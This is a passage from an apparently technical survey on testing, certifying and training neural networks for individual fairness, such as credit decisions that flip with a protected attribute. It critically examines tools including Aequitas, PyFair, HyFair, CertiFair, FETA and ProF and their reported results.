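The stopping rule fails when Themis finds no changed decisions, because p and the margin of error are then both 0. Themis stops after testing the minimum number of people, however small that minimum is, and reports a share of 0.

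### What a clean sample rules out

A better calculation uses the probability that n random tests miss every violation, which is (1 − q)ⁿ if a share q of possible people would get a different decision. This probability is 5% when q is about 3/n, so after 50,000 tests without a violation, the auditor can be 95% confident that q is below 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000.

That rate is low, but the German Credit input space contains 435 trillion possible people, and 6 in 100,000 of them is still about 26 billion.

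Random tests can easily miss rare violations. Suppose a network treats people unfairly only if they are in the top tenth of the range on nine features at once. One random person in a billion meets this condition, so 50,000 tests have a 1 in 20,000 chance of including such a person. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three billion tests.

The rate also doesn't limit the size of the differences. A network's output can have a narrow spike, like those in the hardness proofs, that affects one person in a billion but raises delta-max from almost 0 to 1.

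Sampling is much better suited to estimating averages. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses it to bound the gap between groups' approval rates at a chosen confidence level.

### A small comparison with a verifier

John and colleagues compared random testing with their own verifier on six German Credit models, none of which was a neural network. Random testing found no unfair pairs in 50,000 tests per model. The verifier found unfair pairs in two of the models, taking 9.5 seconds for one and 226 seconds for the other.

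The comparison shows that a large sample can contain no unfair pairs even when the model is unfair. It gives little evidence of how often this happens, because it covers one dataset and only two of the models were known to have unfair pairs. John and colleagues write that testing can take as long as verification or longer, but testing took less time for five of the six models. It took 1.6 to 4.7 minutes for each of those five, while the verifier needed more than 77 minutes for each polynomial model. The verifier was faster for only one model, which it showed to be unfair in 9.5 seconds.

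Unfair pairs are often much easier to find. Huang, Hong and Yu (2024), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, sampled people from the German Credit data and changed their sex at random. In three of five networks, this changed the decision for 1% to 2% of the people. At a rate of 1%, 50,000 tests would find about 500 unfair pairs. The difference may be because Themis draws every combination of features with equal probability, so most of the people it generates may be far from the decision boundary.

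### Searching near known pairs

Aequitas, a tool that Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay presented in 2018, uses the fact that unfair pairs tend to lie close together. It has two phases:

1. In the global phase, it draws random people, changes their protected attribute and keeps those whose decision changes.
2. In the local phase, it takes one of these people, moves one ordinary feature a step up or down, and tests the new person in the same way. It adds any new unfair pair to its list and continues from there.

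*How fair are we?* (2024) lists three versions of the search: random, semi-directed and fully directed. The random version picks the feature and the direction of each step with fixed probabilities. The semi-directed version learns which directions tend to produce unfair pairs, and the fully directed one also learns which features do. According to *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), Aequitas can also retrain the model to reduce the discrimination it has found.

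The first credit score, 0.5·x1 − 0.3·x2 + 0.05·s with a cut-off of 0.20, shows why the local phase is productive. Flipping s changes the decision when 0.5·x1 − 0.3·x2 is at least 0.15 and below 0.20. These applicants form a strip along the decision boundary that covers 10% of all combinations of x1 and x2, which is therefore the success rate of random testing. If the search starts from a random applicant in the strip and changes x1 by 0.01, the new applicant is also in the strip 90% of the time.

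The 90% figure reflects how the search works and doesn't measure how common unfairness is. The thousands of unfair pairs a tester reports may all be variations of the same person.

### Following the gradient

Local search can't begin until the global phase has found an unfair pair, which may take a long time if such pairs are rare. ADF, a tool from 2020, uses the network's gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes to the features alter the output fastest. It starts from people in the dataset:

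1. Pair the person with an otherwise identical one who has a different protected attribute.
2. Compute the gradient for both.
3. On the ordinary features where the two gradients have the same sign, move both people the same way, towards the decision boundary.
4. Repeat until the two decisions differ.

A local phase then looks for more pairs nearby. It mainly changes features with small gradients, since these changes barely affect the output and are likely to leave the two decisions different.

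In the credit example, an applicant with x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1 scores 0.42 with s = 0 and 0.47 with s = 1, so the bank approves both. The gradient is 0.5 for x1 and −0.3 for x2, so lowering x1 by 0.1 and raising x2 by 0.1 reduces both scores by 0.08. After three such steps, the scores are 0.18 and 0.23, and the two applicants are an unfair pair.

The same idea works for the epsilon-delta form. *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adapts a single-step and a multi-step attack from adversarial robustness. The single-step attack moves every feature in the direction of its gradient, as far as the similarity metric allows. With a Mahalanobis metric, the step can go too far, so the tester has to check that the two people are still similar. For the first credit score, a single step from x1 = x2 = 0.5 and s = 0 gives a difference of 0.13, which is exactly delta-max.

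The method can fail on the second credit score. An applicant with x1 = 1 and s = 0 would score 0.20 higher if s were 1. But the extra ReLU unit is off for that applicant, so the gradient for s is zero and the attack leaves s unchanged. It finds a difference of 0.08, while delta-max is 0.28. ADF avoids this error by trying other values of the protected attribute directly, but its search over the ordinary features has the same weakness. Huang and colleagues report that ADF and its successor EIDIG both have vanishing gradients and can get stuck at local optima.

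EIDIG speeds up ADF by giving the global search momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous one, and by computing gradients less often in the local phase. Another successor, NeuronFair, guides its search with the states of the network's internal units. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) lists more recent tools, including MAFT, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone, and Latent Imitator, which is designed to generate natural-looking people.

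### A confidence interval for unfairness

The number of unfair pairs a search finds depends on how long it runs. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) instead combines a gradient search with an ordinary hypothesis test. The auditor needs a similarity metric and a sample of people whose true outcomes are known, such as whether they repaid a loan.

The first step moves each person to a similar one for whom the model performs worse. If x₀ is the person's record, y the true outcome and ℓ the model's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction is, the search climbs the function

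ℓ(f(x), y) − λ·d(x, x₀)²

for a fixed number of small steps. The first term rewards a worse prediction and the second penalises distance from the original person. Directions that the metric ignores, for instance because they only reflect sex or race, carry no penalty.

For each person, the auditor then divides the loss after the move by the loss before it. A ratio near 1 means that the search found no similar person for whom the model does much worse. With n people, let S be the average ratio and V its standard deviation. The test statistic is

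T = S − 1.645·V/√n

which is the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the average ratio in the population. The auditor rejects the claim that the model is fair if T is above a tolerance. Maity and colleagues set this to 1.25, by analogy with the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

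If the average ratio is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 2, the test rejects fairness with 400 people (T = 1.34) but not with 100 (T = 1.17).

The test limits only the rate of false rejections. If the average ratio for this particular search is at most 1.25, the test rejects the model in at most about 5% of samples, regardless of the number of search steps. However, a short search may miss serious unfairness, so passing the test does not prove that a model is fair.

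One of Maity and colleagues' simulations shows how much a short search can miss. The data had two groups that differed on a feature that should not matter. A fair model would give this feature a coefficient of 0, but the test accepted coefficients up to about 1.5. The groups' centres were 3 apart on the feature, so a logistic model with a coefficient of 1.5 could give typical members of each group probabilities of 10% and 90%. With the published step sizes, the search could move a person only about 0.6 along this feature, a fifth of the distance between the groups.

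The loss ratio can also be misleading. If the model's probability for the true outcome falls from 99% to 98%, the loss doubles. If it falls from 60% to 50%, the loss rises by only 36%, although the second change in probability is ten times as large and more likely to affect a decision. Maity and colleagues avoid this problem in a second version that compares error rates before and after the move.

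They applied both versions to the Adult data, without race and sex as inputs, and repeated the experiment ten times with different splits of the data. They also applied the loss version to COMPAS. The table shows the average test statistics, with the number of rejections out of ten in brackets.

| Training method | Adult: balanced accuracy | Adult: loss ratio | Adult: error ratio | COMPAS: loss ratio |
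|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.7% | 3.68 (10) | 2.26 (10) | 2.39 (10) |
| Project: removes directions that predict race or sex | 82.5% | 1.66 (9) | 1.80 (8) | 1.16 (2) |
| Reductions: equalises error rates between groups | 80.0% | 5.71 (10) | 3.28 (10) | 1.76 (10) |
| SenSR: trains for individual fairness | 76.5% | 1.02 (0) | 1.08 (0) | 1.10 (0) |

On the Adult dataset, Reductions almost eliminated the gap in error rates between men and women but made individual fairness worse. Maity and colleagues suggest that Reductions balances the groups by treating similar members of different groups differently. On COMPAS, Reductions slightly improved individual fairness, so group and individual fairness don't always conflict.

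The result for Project probably reflects how sensitive the test is to the metric. Project makes the network ignore the directions that predict race and sex in the training data. The auditors learned their metric from the test data, where those directions are slightly different. If the two sets of directions had matched exactly, moving along them could not have changed the network's output. Maity and colleagues prove that small errors in the metric have a limited effect, but their bound grows exponentially with the length of the search.

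The confidence interval also requires a random sample that is independent of the model's training data and large enough for the normal approximation to hold. The ratios must have a finite variance, which can be a problem if some people's original losses are close to zero. The theorem treats the metric as fixed in advance, so learning it from the audited people, as in the Adult study, weakens the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, which is not true of a ReLU network at the borders between its linear regions. The interval can still be valid for such a network if the search follows a fixed procedure with a fixed number of steps.

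The algorithm as printed also does not ensure that the person it alters remains valid. If changing working hours carries no penalty, the search could produce someone who works a negative number of hours. An auditor should therefore inspect the people it produces before calling a rejected model discriminatory.

### Solving for paths not yet tried

Random and gradient-based searches don't record which parts of the network they have covered. Huang and colleagues' tool PyFair does, using concolic testing, a software engineering technique that runs a program on concrete values while also tracking them as symbols.

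PyFair first joins two copies of the network that share the ordinary features but have separate protected attributes. It then searches for an unfair pair:

1. Run both copies on a concrete pair of people. At each ReLU unit, record the condition that made the unit on or off, as a formula in the input features.
2. For each condition, add a new path to a queue, made up of the conditions before it and the opposite of the condition itself.
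3. Take a path from the queue and ask an SMT solver for a pair that satisfies it. If no such pair exists, close the path.
4. If the solver finds a pair, run the network on it and record the new conditions.
5. Stop when the two decisions differ or the queue is empty.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one protected feature x and one ordinary feature y. Its first hidden unit computes x − y. The search starts with x = 0 and y = 5, which gives −5, so the unit is off. PyFair later looks for inputs with x above y, which turn the unit on. In the seventh round, it finds that people with y = 2 get different decisions for x = 1 and x = 0.

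If an SMT solver can represent the network exactly, an empty queue proves that the network is fair. Exact representation is possible for ReLU networks that end in a comparison with a cut-off, but not for those that PyFair has to run with a sigmoid output. As with other exact methods, the number of paths can double with each ReLU unit.

Huang and colleagues first tested the 25 networks from the Fairify study with a simpler version of their tool, which takes up to 1,500 sampled people and, for each, uses the solver to look for a value of the protected attribute that changes the decision. It found unfair pairs in 23 networks, while Fairify had found them in 19. However, Fairify had only 30 minutes per network, while the new tool ran 30 processes in parallel and took as long as ten hours to find a pair. Within 30 minutes, it had found pairs in 20 networks.

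In four bank networks, the solver found unfair pairs that random testing missed. No decision changed in 100 rounds of 100 random draws, but the solver found an unfair pair after testing between 13 and 590 people. This is probably because the random test tried one new age per person, while the solver could search all ages. The printed algorithm doesn't explicitly restrict the solver to valid ages, so some of these pairs may need checking.

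The full version of PyFair, which uses two copies of the network, can handle several protected attributes at once. It found unfair pairs in 15 of 17 networks. On GC4, a German Credit network with 10 hidden units, it explored every branch in about half an hour and found no unfair pair for age and sex, although Fairify had found unfair pairs for sex alone. The sigmoid may explain the conflict. Even when all ReLU units have fixed states, different people on the same path can get different decisions, and a solver that can't represent the sigmoid exactly may miss such pairs. Huang and colleagues call the GC4 result inconclusive.

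One test of whether PyFair can prove fairness used five German Credit networks with all weights on age set to zero and the sigmoid replaced by a cut-off. It is clear from the weights that these networks are fair with respect to age. PyFair proved this for the two smallest, with 9 and 10 hidden units, in 1,798 and 40 seconds respectively. It ran out of time on those with 50, 100 and 124 units.

Huang and colleagues also applied PyFair to networks retrained with ADF and EIDIG to be fairer. Retraining cut the rate of changed decisions from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%, but PyFair still found an unfair pair in every network. Huang and colleagues conclude that solvers are often better than sampling at detecting subtle bias. Their figures don't support this for these networks, because at a rate of 1%, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of finding an unfair pair, while PyFair took more than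 four hours.

### People with many possible outcomes

All these tools look for two people whom a model treats differently, whereas *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* measures how many different outcomes one person could get as the protected attribute varies. Its tool, HyFair, divides scores from 0 to 1 into 20 bins, each 0.05 wide, and counts how many bins a person's scores fall into. A count of 20 means one person could score anywhere from below 0.05 to above 0.95, depending only on the protected attribute.

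Proving a limit on this count would require a separate copy of the network for each additional outcome, which quickly becomes intractable. HyFair therefore uses exact methods only to find a starting point:

1. A MILP or SMT solver searches for a person whose score changes by more than 0.05 when the protected attribute changes.
2. HyFair runs the network on that person with every possible value of the protected attribute and counts the bins.
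3. A randomised search then tries other people and keeps those with higher counts. One version uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a lower count in order to escape a local optimum.
4. If the search stops improving, the solver supplies a new starting point.

The experiments used 20 of the Adult and bank networks from the Fairify study. With a time limit of 100 seconds, the MILP solver found more unfair pairs than Fairify on 17 of them. On the Adult network AC1, it found 23 pairs on average, compared with 1.4 for Fairify, and took half a second to find the first. Its pairs also came from different parts of the input space, while those from Fairify's SMT solver tended to be close together.

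The randomised search ran for four hours on each of 18 networks. In six of the 12 Adult networks, it found people whose scores fell into all 20 bins when only the protected attribute changed. That requires an attribute with at least 20 values, so it was probably age. A range from below 5% to above 95% for otherwise identical people is hard to justify, even though income varies with age and a large effect of age on predicted income is not necessarily discrimination. In the bank networks, the highest counts were between 6 and 9 bins.

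The most extreme cases were rare. On the Adult network AC2, simulated annealing found an average of 2,245 unfair pairs, but only about four reached the highest count of 19. Retraining could reduce the number of unfair pairs but worsen the most extreme case. On the bank network BM5, it cut the number from 1,608 to 264 but raised the highest count from 6 to 9.

Only weak evidence suggests that simulated annealing is better than a plain random walk. Simulated annealing found a higher maximum in 6 of the 18 networks and a slightly lower one in another, and the two methods tied in the remaining 11. Since both start from pairs that the solver found, their results may be due mostly to the solver.

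On AC2, 97% of the people the random walk tried belonged to unfair pairs by HyFair's definition. Huang and colleagues report that randomly changing race altered the decision for only 0.8% of people on a network also labelled AC2. HyFair counts changes in the score as well as in the decision, and it probably uses a different protected attribute. But the contrast also shows that the success rate of a directed search is a poor measure of the share of people affected.

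HyFair's certificates of fairness are less reliable than its unfair pairs. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* reports two networks, BM4 and BM7, as certified, but it also lists unfair pairs that Fairify found in them. According to the paper, certification depends on the time limit and the choice of starting point. A valid proof would not depend on the starting point, so "certified" may mean only that the solver found no unfair pair in the time allowed.

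The printed MILP also has a flaw. It compares the largest output of each copy of the network, even when those outputs belong to different classes. If one person gets 0.9 for approval and the other gets 0.9 for rejection, the largest outputs are equal and the MILP measures no difference. The flaw doesn't affect networks with a single output.

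## Training networks to be provably fair

When a verifier can neither prove a network fair nor find a counterexample, a developer can look for a better verifier or change the network until a proof succeeds. Several methods change the network, during or after training. Their guarantees differ greatly, and some published guarantees cover less than their wording suggests.

### Adding the worst case to the loss

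Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss on its predictions. Benussi and colleagues add a penalty for unfairness. For a training example xᵢ with the true outcome yᵢ, the new loss is

λ·L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (1 − λ)·|f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ*)|

where L is the usual loss and xᵢ* is the person similar to xᵢ whose output differs most from f(xᵢ). Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary training. They do this for the first half of the run and then lower λ to 0.5.

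Finding xᵢ* means solving a MILP like the one that certifies a finished network, except that one of the two people is fixed. The weights change after every batch, so the solver has to start again for each example on each pass through the data. Training took about three hours on average and almost 12 hours for the slowest network, although none of the networks had more than 64 hidden units. Training the same networks with SenSR, an earlier method that uses gradients to look for xᵢ*, took 3 to 22 seconds.

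The penalty covers only inputs near the training examples, and gradient descent may stop well before the penalty reaches zero, so training alone does not prove that the network is fair. The guarantee comes from running the global verifier on the trained network. Benussi and colleagues write that their method is guaranteed to outperform SenSR for every epsilon up to 0.2, the value they used in training, but the algorithm does not ensure this.

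### What a factor of 78,598 means

Benussi and colleagues compared training methods by their certified bounds under a Mahalanobis metric, with epsilon set to 0.2. For networks with more than one hidden layer, they report that their method's bounds were better than those from ordinary training without the sensitive features by an average factor of 78,598, and better than SenSR's by an average factor of 27,739.

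These factors reflect the size of the denominators more than they reflect fairness. An average ratio of 78,598 means that at least one network had a ratio that high. A bound on a difference between probabilities can't exceed 1, so that network's new bound was at most 1/78,598, or about 0.00001. The solver's precision was also 0.00001, so the ratio depends partly on where the solver stopped.

The average bounds for each dataset give a better idea of the improvement:

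| Dataset | Ordinary, no sensitive features | SenSR | MILP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.848 | 0.063 | 0.006 |
| Payment defaults | 0.230 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| German Credit | 0.090 | 0.107 | 0.002 |

Dividing these averages still gives large gains, by factors of roughly 30 to 140 over ordinary training and 3 to 50 over SenSR.

A bound close to zero also limits the effect of legitimate features. Suppose two people share every category and differ only on five numerical features, each scaled from 0 to 1. They are at most √5, or about 2.24, apart, so 12 steps of at most 0.2 each can connect them. With a bound of 0.006 per step, their probabilities can differ by at most 0.072, however different their ages, hours and savings. With a bound of 0.00001, the limit is 0.00012.

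A network can also reach a tiny bound without changing any decisions. Suppose two similar applicants have scores of 2 and −2 before the final sigmoid, which gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the developer divides all scores by 1,000, the probabilities become 0.5005 and 0.4995. The gap shrinks from 0.76 to 0.001, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the bank still approves one applicant and rejects the other. The penalty encourages this shrinking, although the ordinary part of the loss discourages it by rewarding confident correct predictions.

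It is unclear from the accuracies how much of this happened. On Adult, balanced accuracy rose from 0.718 to 0.761 with MILP training, so these networks did distinguish between people. But plain accuracy fell from 83.1% to 71.5%, below the 76% that a model would get by predicting a low income for everybody.

### CertiFair's two penalties

To avoid solving a MILP at every training step, Khedr and Shoukry penalise an upper bound that fast methods such as symbolic intervals can compute. They try two versions of the penalty. The local one bounds the worst prediction loss among the people similar to each training example. The global one uses the product network, which holds two copies of the model, to bound |f(x) − f(x′)| over the whole input space.

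In deriving the global penalty, Khedr and Shoukry drop the condition that x and x′ are similar, so the penalty applies to the difference between the outputs for any two people, including the best and the worst credit risk. They prove that a network is fair if the bound on this difference reaches zero, but that can happen only if the network gives everyone the same output. In practice the penalty has a small weight and makes the network flatter overall, and the complete verifier then checks the trained network.

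The table shows the share of partitions the verifier proved fair under the flip test, with test accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Local penalty | Global penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.77% (84.55%) | 95.31% (83.25%) | 97.86% (82.33%) |
| German Credit | 14.81% (75.30%) | 82.71% (69.66%) | 92.59% (72.66%) |
| COMPAS | 47.22% (68.30%) | 100% (63.82%) | 100% (65.08%) |
| Law School | 34.16% (87.60%) | 86.45% (86.69%) | 70.10% (84.90%) |

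The advertised improvement of 96% is a rise of 96 percentage points on Adult, where accuracy fell by about two points. Because the verifier is sound, the certified shares are proven fair. Only the COMPAS networks are fair over the whole input space, while the others still have unfair pairs in some partitions.

Khedr and Shoukry also report 100% for an Adult network under the version of the test that lets numerical features differ slightly. Everyone in a partition that passes must get the same decision, so age, working hours and capital gains never affect the outcome. The network predicts income only from categories such as occupation and marital status, yet its accuracy was still 82.34%. Whether this network is an improvement depends on whether income predictions should respond to working hours.

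A heavier penalty eventually makes the network useless. On German Credit with the same tolerance, raising the penalty's weight from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the certified share from 8.64% to 95.06% and lowered accuracy from 74.33% to 73.00%. At a weight of 0.05, the share reached 100% and accuracy fell to 66.33%, no better than approving everyone.

### FETA: a vote at prediction time

A developer can also guarantee attribute-flip fairness without proving anything about the network. *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) combines an applicant's unprotected features with every possible combination of protected values, runs the network on each, and returns the majority decision. Any two applicants who differ only in protected attributes produce the same set of inputs, so they get the same decision, whichever network is used.

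The printed algorithm breaks this guarantee when the vote is tied. It reverses the network's decision on an applicant if the network decides differently for at least half of the combinations. Suppose sex is the only protected attribute, and the network approves a man and rejects the otherwise identical woman. In each case, the network decides differently for one of the two combinations, so the algorithm rejects the man and approves the woman. The paper's formal definition avoids the problem by approving the applicant in every tie.

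Mohammadi and colleagues use a MILP solver to count the votes, because their version of the Adult data has five protected attributes with 212,380 combinations. They report that the solver takes about 9 seconds per applicant, compared with 72 seconds for trying every combination. But the solver should be unnecessary, because trying every combination should take far less time than they report. Their networks have three hidden layers of 16 units, so it requires about half a billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second.

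The vote lowers accuracy if the original network relies heavily on the protected attributes. FETA therefore retrains the network first. For each training example it uses, the solver finds the combination of protected values that reverses the decision and changes the output most. FETA adds the altered example to the training data with the original label. Retraining reduced the share of test people with an unfair counterpart from 89% to 15% on Adult, from 41% to 8% on Law School and from 30% to 18% on German Credit. Retraining doesn't guarantee fairness, so the vote is still necessary afterwards.

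| Dataset | Original accuracy | Vote only | Retraining and vote | No protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 76.70% | 74.20% | 75.30% | 70.30% |
| Adult (new version) | 81.57% | 73.23% | 79.46% | 78.90% |
| Law School | 82.72% | 74.36% | 84.14% | 74.19% |

The last column matters because a model that passes the flip test everywhere bases its decisions only on the ordinary features, so a model that never sees the protected attributes could make exactly the same decisions. A method that aims only at passing the flip test therefore needs evidence that it gives better accuracy than deleting the protected attributes.

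FETA seems more accurate than the model without protected attributes, by as much as ten points on Law School, but it also had more training. Mohammadi and colleagues trained the model without protected attributes for 50 passes on 1% of Adult and 2% of Law School, the same as FETA's retraining. But FETA started from a network already trained for up to 500 passes, apparently on the full training data. On Law School, the model without protected attributes reached 74.19% accuracy, barely above the 72.98% for always giving the most common answer, which suggests that it had hardly learned anything.

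Keeping the attribute during training might help prevent other features from becoming proxies for it. Suppose repayment depends on 0.5·x1 + 0.2·s, and people with s = 1 tend to have higher values of x1. In a model trained without s, the coefficient of x1 will absorb part of the effect of s and rise above 0.5. A model trained with s can learn the two coefficients separately, and a vote over s then removes the effect of s without inflating the coefficient of x1. This model may be less accurate than the one that uses x1 as a proxy, so test accuracy alone won't show the benefit.

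### ProF: repairing a finished network

Retraining is awkward if the developer bought the network or no longer has the data. ProF, a tool that Ma and colleagues presented in May 2026, repairs an existing network using 100 training examples to fix and another 100 to 500 to preserve accuracy. It works in two steps:

1. For each of the 100 people, compute ranges for the last hidden layer that cover everyone similar to that person. Adjust the earlier layers by gradient descent to narrow these ranges.
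2. Use a MILP to find the smallest change to the output layer that gives everyone similar to each of the 100 people the same decision as that person.

In the second step, the solver has to choose the new weights while the hidden units' values are also unknown, and the product of the two is not linear. Ma and colleagues use linear programming duality to replace the worst case over the hidden values with linear conditions.

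Tighter ranges allow smaller repairs. In the earlier symbolic interval example with two hidden units, the output is 1 minus a tenth of each unit's value, and the repair must keep it at 0 or above. Under plain intervals, both units can reach 14 at once, so both weights have to shrink from −0.1 to −0.036. Symbolic intervals limit the sum of the units to 19.6, so weights of −0.051 are enough. The true maximum of the sum is 16, for which weights of −0.0625 would be enough.

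The MILP always has a solution, since setting every output weight to zero gives everyone the same decision. Minimizing the change is meant to keep the repair away from that extreme.

Ma and colleagues repaired networks from the Fairify and FairQuant studies, considering one protected attribute at a time. The tool took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points. All 100 people in each repair set had a local certificate after the repair.

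Outside the repair sets, Ma and colleagues could only test for fairness. Averaged over nine settings, the share of people in the datasets whose decision depended on the protected attribute fell from 10.56% to 0.43%. Among 100,000 random inputs, it fell from 4.79% to 0.33%. The best competing method, GRFT, directly reduces the output differences between known unfair pairs. It lowered the two shares to 3.02% and 1.31% and took about a second.

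Directed searches found more of the remaining unfairness. After the repair for race on Adult, the number of unfair pairs found by one of the four testing tools fell by 26%, and the number found by another fell by 64%. The average reductions across all settings were larger, between 84% and 95%, but these two results show that a proof for 100 people may imply little about the rest of the input space.

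Some of the best results may come from networks that give every applicant the same answer. The two German Credit networks repaired for a single attribute, one for sex and one for age, both had an accuracy of 69.67%, and none of the tests found an unfair pair in either. Networks that approved everybody would also have identical accuracies and no unfair pairs. The COMPAS network repaired for sex is more convincing because the tests found no unfair pairs and its accuracy of 72.06% is far above that of a constant answer.

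### Starting fair and trying to stay fair

Zhang and Sun make the most ambitious claim, which is that training can preserve a global proof. They start with a network that Fairify has certified as fair. They then train it almost normally, except that they randomise the protected attribute each time they use an example. For an attribute with k values, the true value survives with probability

e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

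and otherwise a random other value replaces it. With two values and γ = 0, this is a coin flip.

The argument that the network stays fair during training rests on a lemma about a single update. A network that is fair before the update remains fair after it if every weight meets at least one of two conditions: the gradients of the output with respect to that weight sum to zero over the protected values, or they are the same for every protected value.

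A linear model is enough to refute this. Let f = u·x + w·s, where s is −1 or 1, and let w = 0, so that the model ignores s. The gradient of f with respect to w is s, which sums to zero over its two values. The gradient with respect to u is x, which doesn't depend on s. Both weights meet a condition, so the lemma implies that the model will stay fair. Suppose the model is then trained on two people with x = 0, one with s = 1 who repaid a loan and one with s = −1 who did not. The model gives both a probability of 0.5. Both examples increase w, and one step at Zhang and Sun's learning rate of 0.01 sets it to 0.005. Flipping s now changes the decision for anyone whose u·x is between −0.005 and 0.005.

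The proof wrongly treats an update as the plain sum of the output's gradients. A real update weights each gradient by the error on that example. This error depends on the person's true outcome, which can be correlated with s.

The second condition has a separate problem, because the proof replaces the network with a linear approximation. For example, the network could be f = a + b + s·a·b, where a and b are weights and s is 1 or −1. When both weights are 0, the output doesn't depend on s, and both gradients are 1 for either value of s. But after each weight increases by 0.01, flipping s changes f by 0.0002. This error is tiny, but such errors can add up over the thousands of steps in training.

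Randomising the attribute fixes part of the first problem. If a coin flip replaces s, the new value carries no information about repayment, so the expected change in w is zero. If the true value is kept more often than not, some of the correlation remains, and so does some of the expected change. Even with a coin flip, an actual batch rarely leaves w exactly unchanged. In the linear example, one batch of 64 people would typically move it by about 0.0006. Zhang and Sun bound the probability of large deviations and note that bigger samples reduce them. But with continuous features, any nonzero w leaves some possible applicants close enough to the cut-off for s to change the decision.

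Their main theorem therefore states that the updated network is "expected to be individually fair", and its proof also needs a variance to approach zero. The next proposition replaces "expected" with "guaranteed" without further argument. They give a plausible reason why the effect of the protected attribute should stay small, but not a certificate of individual fairness.

Zhang and Sun report verification only for the starting networks and argue that their method makes later verification unnecessary. They could have checked the trained networks with Fairify or FairQuant.

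### What the starting networks do

The starting networks were easy to verify because most seem to give everybody the same answer. Zhang and Sun list the networks' accuracies as 75.4% for Adult, 55.6% for COMPAS, 68.0% for Health and 73.7% for Law School. Always giving the more common answer would score exactly the same, according to the class shares that Ruoss and colleagues list for their test sets. The other two networks, for Bank Marketing and German Credit, don't fit this pattern.

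One would expect the suggested starting weights, for example ±e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00005), to produce the same answer for every applicant. The networks have six layers, and each one shrinks an applicant's features by a large factor, so only the last constant term matters by the output. A proof that such a network is fair is correct, but it provides no information about the network after training.

### The comparison on six datasets

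Zhang and Sun compared their method with ordinary training, LCIFR's fair encoder, the distributional training of Wicker and colleagues, and the MILP training of Benussi and colleagues. They measured the percentage of people in each test set for whom the decision stayed the same when the protected attribute changed. The table shows this percentage, with accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset (attribute) | Ordinary | LCIFR | Distributional | MILP | Zhang and Sun |
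|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 96.4 (83.3) | 100 (83.1) | 99.7 (83.2) | 94.7 (83.1) | 100 (83.2) |
| Bank (age) | 84.2 (89.0) | 99.9 (88.5) | 100 (87.9) | 96.9 (88.0) | 100 (88.5) |
| German Credit (sex) | 87.0 (75.5) | 100 (75.0) | 100 (70.5) | 90.0 (75.0) | 100 (75.0) |
| COMPAS (race) | 90.1 (72.5) | 100 (66.4) | 100 (55.4) | 95.7 (56.0) | 100 (67.8) |
| Health (sex) | 64.1 (80.7) | 99.1 (80.9) | 100 (68.9) | 96.6 (70.1) | 100 (80.7) |
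| Law School (sex) | 25.6 (84.4) | 51.1 (84.4) | 90.4 (84.0) | 98.6 (75.7) | 100 (84.4) |

Their networks reached 100% in every row and lost little or no accuracy, except on COMPAS. Training on Adult took 122 seconds, 2% longer than ordinary training and about a quarter of the time LCIFR took. They also trained a network with 8.4 million parameters, far more than a complete verifier can handle.

The first two figures in the Law School row, which looks the most dramatic, are doubtful. Ruoss and colleagues report the same two figures, 25.6% and 51.1%, for this dataset, but as the shares of people they could certify when both race and sex may change. The test here changes only sex, and a certified share is only a lower bound on the share of people whose decision is unaffected. If Zhang and Sun reused those numbers, the row compares proofs for two of the methods with simple tests for the others.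 Mohammadi and colleagues found that changing race, sex or both altered the decision for 41% of people with their ordinary Law School network, leaving 59% unaffected. Their network was different, but this result makes 25.6% for sex alone look too low.

Some of the methods used for comparison also performed suspiciously badly. On COMPAS, the distributional and MILP networks were about as accurate as always giving the same answer, and on Health they were only slightly better. More careful tuning might have improved them.

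The table also has no network trained without the protected attribute. Such a network would score 100% in every row by construction, and nobody would need to verify its starting point. Its accuracy would probably be close to Zhang and Sun's, since replacing the attribute with a coin flip gives the network no more information than removing the column. For the same reason, their method can't separate the effect of the attribute from that of its proxies, whereas training with the true values can.

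A developer who has trained a network this way can still get an exact guarantee by setting all first-layer weights on the protected attribute to zero. The output then doesn't depend on that attribute for any possible applicant. If the training worked as intended, those weights already had little influence, so zeroing them should barely reduce accuracy.

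## How far a certificate carries over to real decisions

A lender could use a network that passes the flip test for every possible applicant and still treat people badly. Other certificates don't rule this out either. For example, a proof of epsilon-delta fairness covers only one metric, one set of valid inputs and one kind of output, and it usually assumes exact arithmetic.

### One model, two metrics

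Suppose a model gives the probability of a loan as 0.2 + 0.5·a + 0.1·h, where a is the applicant's savings and h is the time at their current address, both scaled from 0 to 1. The distance between two applicants is w₁·|gap in a| + w₂·|gap in h|. With epsilon at 0.1, the largest difference comes from using up the whole distance on one feature, so

delta-max = 0.1 × max(0.5/w₁, 0.1/w₂)

as long as the gap fits within the feature's range.

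The lender gives both features a weight of 1. Delta-max is then 0.05, so the model is fair for delta = 0.06. A consumer group argues that savings mostly reflect family wealth, so it halves their weight. Delta-max rises to 0.10 and the model is now unfair, though neither side has made a mistake. For example, two applicants with the same h and savings of 0.4 and 0.6 are an unfair pair under the group's metric, but under the lender's metric they are 0.2 apart, which is too far for them to be compared.

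Defenders of individual fairness can reply that the two sides now know they disagree about one number, since the model passes if savings have a weight of at least 5/6 and time at the address has a weight of at least 1/6.

Lowering a weight makes more pairs similar, so delta-max cannot fall. If several groups propose weights, an auditor can use the lowest weight proposed for each feature, and a certificate under those weights holds for every proposal. However, a network can fail this stricter test even if it passes under each proposal separately.

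### Learning a metric

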